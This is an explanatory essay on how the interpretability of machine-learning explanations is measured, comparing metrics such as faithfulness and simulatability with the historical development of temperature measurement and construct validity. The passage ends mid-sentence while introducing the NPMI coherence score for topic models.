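# Measuring How Interpretable an Explanation Is, and How the Concept and Its Metrics Developed Together

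## What an interpretability metric is supposed to measure

In machine learning, interpretability is how well a person can understand a model, either by looking at it directly or through an explanation. An interpretability metric is a rule that assigns a number to a model or an explanation, so that people can compare models or explanations and judge whether one explanation method works better than another. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use metrics needing no human participants, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which ones to use. Researchers also disagree about what "interpretable" means, and each disagreement reinforces the other.

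### Models and explanations

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. Developers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which tunes the settings on past examples until the function's outputs come close to the right ones. An output might be "refuse" for a loan application or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next word. Nobody writes the settings by hand, so the trained model can puzzle its own developers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

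A neural network is built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, its activation. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If changing that activation by hand also pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things, they would conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. Many neurons, however, respond strongly to several things that a person would consider unrelated.

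An explanation is anything offered to make a model's behaviour or inner workings understandable. A model that is simple enough to read can serve as its own explanation. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the standard cases. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so each weight shows how its input affects the prediction. A decision tree is a branching set of if-then rules that a reader can follow. Both become unreadable when they grow too large, and a linear model with hundreds of inputs is far too large to read.

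Larger models need some other kind of explanation. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several families of methods for computing these numbers. The easiest to picture is deletion: remove one part of the input, run the model again, and take the change in output as that part's score. In its plainest form,

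$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } i),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$. Suppose a model rates a film review 0.9 positive, and 0.3 once the word "superb" is gone. Then "superb" scores 0.6. The scores leave out how the model uses the word. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, borrows a comparison for this from Rudin and colleagues: a real-estate agent who tells a client that the roof and the backyard determined the price of a house, and doesn't tell them how.

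Another kind of explanation describes a component of the network, rather than a particular decision, in a sentence such as "this neuron responds to the word blue". Large networks have too many parts for people to inspect by hand, so researchers now have language models write many of these descriptions.

### The reader and the task

A score for any of these explanations can change with the model, the explanation itself, the person reading it, or what that person is trying to do.

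It is hard for a reader to tell a flaw in an explanation from a flaw in the model it explains. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with a program that labels a photograph as a bird and a heat map of the regions that supposedly determined the label. If the map highlights an odd region, the viewer cannot tell whether the model relies on the wrong part of the picture or the mapping method has misreported a sensible model. A low rating from that viewer could therefore reflect a problem with either the model or the explanation.

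Interpretability depends just as much on the reader. Leblanc defines it as the capacity of a given person, whom he calls the judge, to understand how a model decides on a given task. Two judges can form quite different ideas of the same model, and Leblanc concludes that interpretability is an opinion. That seems to go too far, because an experimenter can measure how well a particular reader predicts a particular model, even if the result differs between readers. It follows only that a score means little unless we know whose understanding it describes. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with the rater's cultural background.

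ISO/IEC's technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) takes an explanation's task into account by setting separate objectives for users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people about whom a system makes decisions. It sorts their needs by expertise, completeness and depth, among other properties.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

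Most metrics are meant to measure one of three properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the first two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they suggest that being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

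They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. This is true of opaque models, though someone with a short formula can check a claim about it. For opaque models, researchers therefore use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for faithfulness. A common proxy is fidelity, which is how often the explanation gives the same answer as the model. It can be measured over many inputs if the explanation is definite enough to work as a decision rule. But two rules can reach the same answers in different ways. A rule based on postcodes may almost perfectly match the answers of a model that uses income, and still be false as an account of how that model works.

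Simulatability is about what a reader can do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they test this in two ways. In forward simulation, people study explained examples and then predict the model's output on fresh inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input, its output and an explanation, and predict what the model will do when someone edits that input. People can often guess a good deal with no explanation at all, so the figure of interest is the gain. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, write it as

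$$\Delta = \text{Score}^{(2)} - \text{Score}^{(1)},$$

the accuracy of predictions made with the explanation minus the accuracy of those made without it. The gain can be negative.

An explanation can help people without accurately describing the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine heat maps that mark random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would find the maps with content words more convincing, rely on the model in just those cases, and do better at their work, even though the maps contain nothing about how the model reached its answers.

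### A refused loan

In this invented example, a bank uses a linear model with forty inputs, such as income, existing debts, missed payments and postcode. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and the bank refuses applicants whose total is below a threshold. A refused applicant asks why, and the bank considers three replies.

The first explanation is short and roughly right. The applicant learns from it that their debts exceed 40 percent of their income and that they missed a payment last year, and those two inputs carry the largest weights. The second is complete and contains all forty terms, their weights and the threshold. The third is a warm, well-written paragraph about how recently the applicant started their current job, but it is false because the weight on time in the job is practically zero.

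The bank measures four things about each reply. Length is the number of words. For agreement with the model, the bank treats the reply as a rule, applies it to 1,000 other applicants, and counts how often the result matches the model's decision. For prediction, a separate group of customers reads each reply and then guesses the model's decisions on new applications, half of which the model refuses. Customers who have read no reply get 60 percent right. Satisfaction is the average rating on a scale from 1 to 7.

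| Measure | Short, roughly right | Complete, forty terms | Fluent, false | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 20 | 310 | 60 | short, false, complete |
| Agreement with the model | 86% | 100% | 58% | complete, short, false |
| Readers' correct predictions | 78% | 66% | 51% | short, complete, false |
| Readers' satisfaction | 4.8 | 2.4 | 6.2 | false, short, complete |

Each measure ranks the explanations differently. The complete formula agrees best with the model because it is the model, but it raises readers' scores only 6 points above what they could already guess, since few people can add up forty weighted terms in their heads. Readers like the false paragraph best, although it lowers their scores by 9 points.

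Averaging the four measures produces a single ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights, and whoever sets them has already decided what interpretability is. If the bank rescales each measure to run from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best and weights all four equally, the short reply scores 0.82, the false paragraph 0.47 and the complete formula 0.39. The bank would then be rating a false explanation above a true and complete one. The complete formula comes first if agreement gets a little over two thirds of the weight and the other three measures share the rest equally.

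The figures also depend on the reader and the task. Customers with the complete formula will predict the model perfectly if they are given a spreadsheet. The short reply works well for an applicant who wants to know what to fix, but not for an auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood, because postcode is one of the thirty-eight inputs it omits.

Experiments have also found that explanations that are well liked or fluently written may not do much to help a reader predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates and found no sign that the students' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them. The students rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. The study was small, with margins of error of around ten percentage points on each method's effect, so it could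 have missed a modest link between ratings and helpfulness. Hong and Roth used a language model as the reader. Plainly worded explanations that quoted the most influential sentence raised its rate of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model it was predicting. When another language model rewrote the attributions in more fluent prose, the gain was about 2 points.

In the experiments of *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants predicted a text classifier's outputs only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help them, even when the classifier was a linear model, which people usually consider readable. Satisfaction questionnaires may also measure fewer distinct qualities than they appear to. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports that ratings of six supposedly different qualities of an explanation overlapped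 too much to count as separate, perhaps because readers were mostly reporting how much they liked the explanation.

### The contrast with predictive accuracy

A model's accuracy is much easier to measure than its interpretability. To test how well the loan model predicts default, the bank runs it on past borrowers whose histories it knows and counts how often the prediction matches what happened. Some of the labels may be wrong or missing (a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay), but everyone agrees that predictions should be checked against actual repayment. Molnar and colleagues contrast this with interpretability, where researchers have no correct explanation to compare against and no satisfactory definition. Lipton in 2016 and Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017 had already complained about the definition.

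The lack of a correct explanation to compare against and the lack of a definition are separate problems, though people often treat them as one. Identifying a correct explanation would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which researchers don't have. For this reason, according to Sun, it remains unclear whether current metrics for written explanations capture faithfulness, mere consistency between a model's outputs, or something narrower still. The bank in the example owns the formula and knows every fact about how the model works, but it still has to choose among the three replies. Better tools for seeing inside neural networks would therefore not be enough to settle how to score explanations.

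We have to know what interpretability is to choose among length, agreement, prediction and satisfaction as measures of it. To find out what it is, we would want to measure many explanations with many readers and see which properties occur together and which make a difference, but that already requires a measure.

Measurement specialists would call this a question of construct validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it claims to measure. It cites work by Jacobs and Wallach showing that fairness metrics routinely measured something other than their stated targets. This mismatch could be detected because the targets had been stated. When a target is vague, the vagueness becomes part of the measurement error, a component that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls definitional uncertainty.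 In the loan example, testing ten times as many customers would narrow the margin of error around the 78 percent, but it would not help establish whether that figure measures interpretability.

Researchers can break the circle by stipulating a definition. Hase and Bansal more or less do this when they define an interpretable model as a simulatable one. This gives the number a clear meaning, but it excludes anything simulatability leaves out, such as the auditor's concern about postcode. Sun holds instead that no single metric is sufficient for every task, but this doesn't settle which reply to send when two metrics disagree. Researchers can also start with a rough measure and use its failures to correct both the measure and the concept, as people did with thermometers before they had a theory of heat.

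## How temperature and mental traits were measured before they were defined

People used thermometers for more than two centuries before physicists could define temperature without referring to a particular fluid. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang argues that people improved thermometers, with nothing better to check them against, by using each rough standard to help build the next, and that their idea of temperature changed along with their instruments. Psychologists later had much the same difficulty measuring traits such as anxiety, and the methods they developed in the 1950s apply almost directly to interpretability metrics.

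### From sensation to fixed points

The earliest standard for temperature was how hot or cold things felt. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang describes an old experiment that shows why this is a poor standard. Someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same bucket of lukewarm water, which feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, a glass tube in which liquid rises as it gets warmer, gives a single reading for that bucket. It has no numbers, so it can show which of two things is hotter but not by how much. People first trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly matched what they felt. Later, when the two conflicted, they trusted the thermoscope. Chang calls this the principle of respect, meaning that a new standard has to agree reasonably well with the old one but may overrule it in particular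 cases.

Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, objects that people's sense of touch was not wrong, because felt warmth depends on an object's material and texture and the state of the hand as well as on temperature. A block of metal and a block of wood left outside overnight have the same temperature, but the metal feels colder. Norsen argues that thermoscopes helped people separate temperature from these other influences, and that later efforts to improve thermometers presupposed a concept of temperature. The second claim seems right, but by Norsen's own account people formed the concept only after crude instruments gave readings that clashed with their sensations, so the concept initially depended on the measure. The feeling of having understood an explanation could likewise come from the explanation's accuracy, fluency or familiarity, so researchers may need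 to separate these influences too.

To give a thermoscope a numerical scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists early choices including melting butter (1688), blood heat (Isaac Newton, 1701) and the cellars of the Paris Observatory (1708). According to Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, even the best thermometers of the time gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, and in 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to resolve the discrepancy.

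The boiling point varied with air pressure, so the committee recommended a standard pressure. But it also depended on the vessel and on the air dissolved in the water. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and at 100.0°C in metal. Jean-André De Luc, who sat on the committee, once spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, and this worked well. People relied on this method for a century before John Aitken discovered that it worked partly by luck, because steam condenses at a steady temperature only if there is dust in the air. Chang concludes that if nature does not supply fixed points, "they must be manufactured".

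### Choosing between thermometers

Two fixed points settle only two places on the scale. A maker who marks the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divides the tube evenly in between, is using the rule

$$\text{reading} = 100 \times \frac{V - V_0}{V_{100} - V_0},$$

where $V$ is the volume of the liquid and $V_0$ and $V_{100}$ are its volumes at the two fixed points. Every thermometer built this way agrees with every other at 0 and 100, whatever liquid is inside. In between they disagree, as these readings from Chang's book show:

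| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When mercury has gone through half of its expansion, alcohol has gone through 44 percent of its own and water only 26 percent. At most one of the three can be expanding uniformly with temperature, and we can't tell which from the readings. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). As the NYU notes set it out, we want to know a quantity $X$, here temperature, but can observe only $Y$, the volume of a liquid. To infer $X$ from $Y$ we need a law, $X = f(Y)$. But to test the law we would have to compare values of $Y$ with values of $X$, which we need the law to obtain.

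De Luc tried to avoid the problem by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, which he expected to reach a temperature exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton objected in 1808 that such mixtures were of little use until someone had tested that assumption, and testing it would require a trustworthy thermometer.

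In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agree when their construction varies. Mercury thermometers disagreed depending on the glass used. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5°C and mercury in another read 354.0°C. Regnault's air thermometers, which measured temperature by the pressure of the air inside them, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, even with air of different densities. His test required no theory of heat, only the assumption that a body has one temperature at a time, so two thermometers giving different readings for it cannot both be right. He used mercury thermometers to estimate the temperature of a little air in the thin tubes of his apparatus, where their errors were too small to matter.

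Self-agreement is not enough to make an instrument valid. Thermometers all stuck at 20 degrees would pass Regnault's test, but they would fail the principle of respect because they wouldn't rank a hot bath above a cold one. The test also couldn't have decided between two types of thermometer if each type gave consistent readings but the two types disagreed.

In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) presents a version of this test for machine learning. Two thermometers that use trained models to convert sensor data into temperatures can both pass the usual accuracy checks and still disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable only if it is the same for every model that the same training procedure could equally well have produced. Interpretability researchers who score explanations with a trained model could retrain that model and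 check whether the scores change.

### The definition of temperature

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that did not depend on any particular substance. He based it on an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat at a hot place and produces work as heat passes to a cold one. In his first version, in 1848, a degree was the step in temperature across which a unit of heat always yields the same amount of work. James Joule then persuaded him that the engine converts some of the heat into work, and by 1854 he had changed the definition to

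$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2},$$

where $Q_1$ is the heat the engine takes in at temperature $T_1$ and $Q_2$ the heat it gives off at $T_2$. An ideal engine that takes in 400 units of heat and gives off 300 is working between temperatures in the ratio of 4 to 3.

A reading of 200 on the air thermometer corresponded to about 180 on the 1848 scale, but it differed from the 1854 scale by less than 0.2. Joule had suggested, and Thomson confirmed, that a quantity in the theory of engines was almost exactly inversely proportional to air-thermometer temperature, counted from absolute zero. Thomson built the 1854 definition on that relationship, which explains the close agreement and means that the instrument helped to shape the definition.

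The definition then helped to correct the instrument. Joule and Thomson forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured how much they cooled. An ideal gas would not cool, so they could use the cooling to calculate how far a real gas thermometer departs from the absolute scale. However, the correction formula contains the absolute temperature it is meant to find. According to the NYU notes, Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier handled this in 1887 by putting the uncorrected air reading into the formula and recalibrating the thermometer with the result. They could then repeat the calculation with the better reading. The working standard was still an instrument. *The Problem of Coordination* (2025) recounts that the first international temperature scale, in 1889, relied on a hydrogen thermometer and two fixed points.

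### Epistemic iteration and its rivals

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and use what they learn to refine or correct the standard. The NYU notes give two ways this can produce progress. Enrichment adds to a standard without contradicting it, as when makers put numbers on thermoscopes. Self-correction changes the standard itself, as when Regnault used thermometers to find faults in thermometers. Chang judges progress by virtues such as accuracy, consistency and scope. He does not require each step to come closer to the truth, because nobody could check whether it had.

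Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts this history but thinks that successful measurement can also be evidence of stable features of the world that do not depend on anyone's interests. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in several unrelated ways. Some used the jiggling of small particles in a liquid, while others used the charge of the electron or the blue of the sky. The methods rested on different assumptions but gave similar values, which Isaac takes as evidence of such a feature.

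Operationalism avoids the problem by making the measuring procedure the meaning of the concept. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". He had a practical reason to worry about this, because he had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known pressure gauge broke down at those pressures. On a strict reading of his statement, the mercury, alcohol and water thermometers measure three different quantities, so their different readings do not conflict.

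The drawback is that nobody can ever find such a measure at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that a procedure is automatically valid if it defines its own concept. The philosopher Carl Hempel also argued that science would end up with an unmanageable number of lengths and temperatures. Bridgman himself later conceded that his statement was "obviously going too far" when taken out of context. His milder advice is still useful. He suggested treating two procedures as measuring two things until someone shows that their results agree where both apply. The bank in the refused-loan example would then report length, agreement, prediction and satisfaction under those names, and would not call any of them interpretability.

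The alternative is to define the concept first and measure it afterwards, as some people tried to do with temperature. In the eighteenth century, William Irvine and his followers took heat to be a fluid, caloric, and defined absolute temperature as the amount of caloric in a body divided by the body's capacity to hold it. This exact definition let them calculate where absolute zero should lie, and Irvine got −900°F. Measurements by Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace gave anything from −600°C to −14,000°C. Caloric does not exist, and it took measurements to show how badly the definition worked. Thomson was in a better position partly because he could calculate with data that Regnault had collected using ordinary instruments.

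### Construct validity

Temperature can be defined from the theory of an ideal heat engine, but psychologists have no comparable basis for defining anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, considers traits that have no accepted standard to check a test against. It calls such a trait a construct and proposes judging the test by whether its scores behave as a theory of the trait predicts. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before an exam and fall after successful treatment. If they don't, the test or the theory could be wrong, and the psychologist may revise either. Construct validity therefore requires the concept to mean more than the test, which strict operationalism denies.

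Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this into a calculation in 1959. They proposed that researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores from other methods of measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if its scores do not agree too closely with measures of other traits.

In this invented example, two teams measure anxiety and irritability in several hundred people, using a questionnaire and ratings by a friend. The figures are correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

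| Pair of scores | What the pair shares | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety by questionnaire, anxiety by friend | trait | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Irritability by questionnaire, irritability by friend | trait | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Anxiety and irritability, both by questionnaire | method | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Anxiety and irritability, both by friend | method | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Anxiety by questionnaire, irritability by friend | neither | 0.15 | 0.20 |
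| Irritability by questionnaire, anxiety by friend | neither | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Team A's scores agree best when they measure the same trait, whereas Team B's agree best when they come from the same method. Team B's questionnaire may mostly record how readily people complain about themselves, and the friends' ratings may reflect how much they like the person. If Team B had looked only at the top two rows, it would have found positive correlations and might have been satisfied with its measures.

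Interpretability questionnaires with overlapping ratings already have Team B's problem. The mismatch between ratings and helpfulness in Hase and Bansal's study may be a failure of convergence. The ratings may have been a bad measure of understanding, or satisfaction and simulatability may be separate things that people have been calling by one name, in which case the concept needs revising.

Correlations are limited evidence because two measures can agree by sharing a mistake. Two interpretability metrics, for example, might correlate because both give higher scores to short explanations. The psychologist Denny Borsboom therefore sets a stricter condition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. The same entry reports the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's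 complaint that psychologists studying well-being often avoid theorising and rely on respondents' own beliefs about happiness, which reduces validation to a technical exercise.

Joel Michell argues that psychologists rarely check whether a trait is a quantity at all. A thermoscope can show that one bath is warmer than another, but it gives no meaning to the claim that one difference in warmth is twice as big as another. Likewise, on a satisfaction scale from 1 to 7, the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 6 to 7. The bank in the loan example treated such steps as equal when it averaged its four measures.

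### Where the comparison with temperature breaks down

Regnault's test depended on a bucket of water having the same temperature whoever reads the thermometer, but interpretability varies with the reader and the task. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* similarly finds that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not of quality of life. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty have too many aspects for a single number to capture, and that researchers should use several measures, depending on their goals and values.

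A defender of iteration can answer that the boiling point varies too, and that the Royal Society's committee dealt with this by stating the pressure. An interpretability score could likewise be reported for a specified reader and task, such as a bank customer predicting the decision on a new application without a calculator. Researchers could then check whether repeated measurements agree. This reply works, but it has a serious limitation, because nobody knows how to convert a score for applicants into a score for auditors, whereas physicists can convert a boiling point at one pressure into a boiling point at another. The dependence on readers is therefore a strong reason to doubt that interpretability will ever have a single scale, but a much weaker reason not to develop several narrower concepts, each together with its own measure.

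Interpretability researchers also have no agreed fixed points. Participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* could barely predict a linear model's output, so even a linear model is a doubtful example of high interpretability, and it is just as debatable whether a network with random weights should count as zero. This need not worry the defender much, because early thermometry also used doubtful fixed points, such as melting butter and the Paris cellars. A more serious difference is that the three thermometers in the table give different numbers but put all five temperatures in the same order, whereas the bank's four measures put three explanations in four different orders. Researchers are therefore looking for fixed points before they have a measure that ranks explanations consistently, as a dependable thermoscope ranks temperatures.

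They could try to get one by using models whose workings they already know, and requiring that any measure rank a true account of the model above a false one. In the loan example, this rules out satisfaction, which ranked the false paragraph first, and length, which ranked it above the complete formula. The remaining measures, agreement and prediction, both rank the false paragraph last and differ only in how they rank the other two replies. The requirement makes some degree of faithfulness part of what "interpretable" means, so a change in the concept would have improved the choice of measures, much as we would expect from Chang's account.

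The greatest difficulty for the argument is that researchers tune explanation methods to score well on a metric, whereas nobody can make mercury expand more evenly. Researchers improve a measure over time by finding its faults in the results, and tuning can hide those faults. A defender's best reply is to keep a second measure out of the tuning and check whether the two measures begin to disagree.

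Temperature is also a case we know about because it turned out well. Chang accepts that iteration can reach a dead end, as he thinks alchemy did, and that there is no fixed recipe for moving from one stage to the next. According to the HPS Podcast, when psychiatrists asked him whether their constantly changing diagnostic categories meant that they weren't studying anything real, he replied that changing categories are acceptable if each revision builds on the last. That standard is a little too lenient, because a field could keep revising its categories for decades without making progress. Isaac's emphasis on convergence suggests a stricter test. For a given reader and task, measures that rest on different assumptions, such as readers' predictions and experiments on a model's internal workings, should rank explanations more and more similarly over time.

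## Counting parts: model size as the measure, up to 2016

Until well into the 2010s, researchers who measured interpretability mostly counted a model's parts. They counted the leaves of a decision tree, which hold its predictions, or all its nodes, which also include the tests leading to those predictions. For a set of rules they counted the conditions, and for a linear model they counted the inputs with non-zero weights. They took models with fewer parts to be more interpretable.

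Researchers wanted readable models before they began using size to measure readability. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, point to Ryszard Michalski, who in 1983 thought it crucial that the output of a learning program resemble the way people represent knowledge. In 1994 Yves Kodratoff complained that comprehensibility was ill-defined and asked for objective definitions, but researchers went on using size in the meantime.

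### Why size appealed

A computer can count leaves instantly, without any participants, and everyone who counts gets the same answer. A training procedure can also use the count directly, by looking for the model $m$ with the lowest value of

$$\text{error}(m) + \lambda \times \text{size}(m),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of one extra part. Suppose one tree has 8 leaves and gets 10 percent of cases wrong, while another has 20 leaves and gets 8 percent wrong. At a price of half a percentage point per leaf, the totals are 14 and 18, so the procedure picks the small tree. At a tenth of a point per leaf they are 10.8 and 10, and it picks the large one. The developer chooses the price, and no reader has any say in it.

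Developers had another reason to penalise size. A model with too many parts tends to memorise chance patterns in its training examples and then do badly on new cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that learning algorithms need a bias towards simplicity for this reason, but they deny that this bias makes the resulting rules more interpretable. Their example is a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply its two rules, but they conflict with what people know about weather.

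Anyone who measures interpretability by counting a model's parts assumes that each part takes every reader the same effort, and that a reader has to take in the whole model. This approach has some basis in psychology, since George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold only about seven items in working memory. But an item can be a familiar group of things, so the number of items depends on what the reader already knows. As late as 2000, Michael Pazzani wrote, in a passage that Fürnkranz and colleagues quote, that there had been "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible".

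### Early tests on readers

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues ran one of the first such tests in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). They gave people problems to solve using a decision table, a binary tree, ordinary if-then rules, or "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in a weighted sum. They recorded accuracy, response time and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better on all three, and participants found them easiest to use.

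Participants in that experiment also answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger, as Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues report in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*. This supports counting parts to compare models in the same format, but it doesn't help compare formats, because nobody knows how many tree nodes are equivalent to one table row. The participants were also all business students who had never used any of the formats.

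Alex Freitas raised broader doubts in a 2014 position paper, which treated size as too simple a notion of comprehensibility. According to Piltaver and colleagues, he noted that a tree's structure can force it to include irrelevant inputs and repeat the same subtree in several branches. Each repetition adds to the count, though a reader may need to work out the subtree only once. Others worried about models that were too small. Tapio Elomaa had argued in 1994 that people resist very simple accounts of complicated relationships.

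Freitas's paper prompted a more careful experiment by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), reported in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves, though some people answered only the first part. Participants used the trees to classify cases, say what would have to change for a case to be classified differently, check claims, and look for unusual cases. Participants also rated how hard each of 11 trees was to understand. The number of leaves was a very close proxy for the average rating, with a correlation of 0.97.

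But when people used a tree to answer a question, their speed and how hard they found the question depended most on how far down the tree they had to go. The tree's size mattered less, so a large tree can be easy to use if most questions end near the top.

The same participants compared trees side by side on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means "much more comprehensible". On average, they favored a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by 1.92 points, a tree with meaningful labels over one with random labels by 1.54, and a graphical drawing over a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31. Labels and drawing style don't change the number of leaves, so the correlation of 0.97 depended on holding both fixed. Piltaver and colleagues also warn against extending their results to much larger trees.

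Readers' expertise also mattered. Data-mining experts found the unusual cases 89 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for students. Fürnkranz and colleagues later found no general preference for short rules over long ones. However, they asked people which rule was more plausible, and a reader can find a rule convincing without being able to apply it.

### The intruding word

The results from people in these experiments mostly qualified the standard measure, but in research on topic models they contradicted it. A topic model analyzes a large collection of documents to find "topics", each of which assigns a probability to every word, and describes each document as a mixture of those topics. A user normally sees only a topic's most probable words, such as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting", and infers that the topic is about art.

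Researchers scored these models on how well they predicted text, using held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to documents it has not seen. Perplexity gives the same information on a scale where lower is better. Papers would report the score and then print a few sensible-looking topics, as if models that predicted better also had more meaningful topics.

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested this. They fitted three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 or 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, giving 18 models. For each topic they took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked eight online workers to pick the one that didn't belong.

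In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". If the other five words have nothing in common, people can only guess. The score for topic $k$ of model $m$, called model precision, is the share of readers who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP}_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of readers, $i_{k,s}^m$ is the word that reader $s$ picks, $\omega_k^m$ is the real intruder, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight readers pick "apple", the topic scores 7/8, or 0.875. One of the *Times* topics had the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight readers picked "taxis", which the model had put there itself, so the topic could score at most 0.125.

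In a second task, readers saw the title and opening of a document with four topics and picked the topic that didn't belong. The score compares the share of the document that the model assigns to the true intruder with the share it assigns to the topic the reader picked. Readers' choices matched the models' topic assignments well for an article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and poorly for one called "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

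The correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together, predicted unseen text best in most of the comparisons. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average log-likelihood per word was −7.39, compared with −7.43 and −7.44 for the other two models (closer to zero is better). But it generally did worst in the tests with readers. Across the 18 models, those that predicted text better tended to have lower model precision.

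Part of this may be an artefact of the test. Chang and colleagues point out that in a model with correlated topics, the intruder may come from a closely related topic, which makes it harder to spot even if the topic being tested is sensible. The test also had only eight readers per topic. The evidence that better prediction makes topics less interpretable is therefore fairly weak, but the experiment did show that researchers couldn't assume better prediction makes topics more interpretable. It also gave "interpretable" a more definite meaning for topics, which is that people can recognise what the words have in common.

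### Replacing the readers

Experiments with readers are slow and expensive, and Chang and colleagues had already suggested a computational proxy for their judgments. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, describe what followed. David Newman and colleagues in 2010, and Jey Han Lau and colleagues in 2014, found that scores based on how often a topic's words occur near each other agreed with human judgments. The usual choice became normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words $w_i$ and $w_j$ it is

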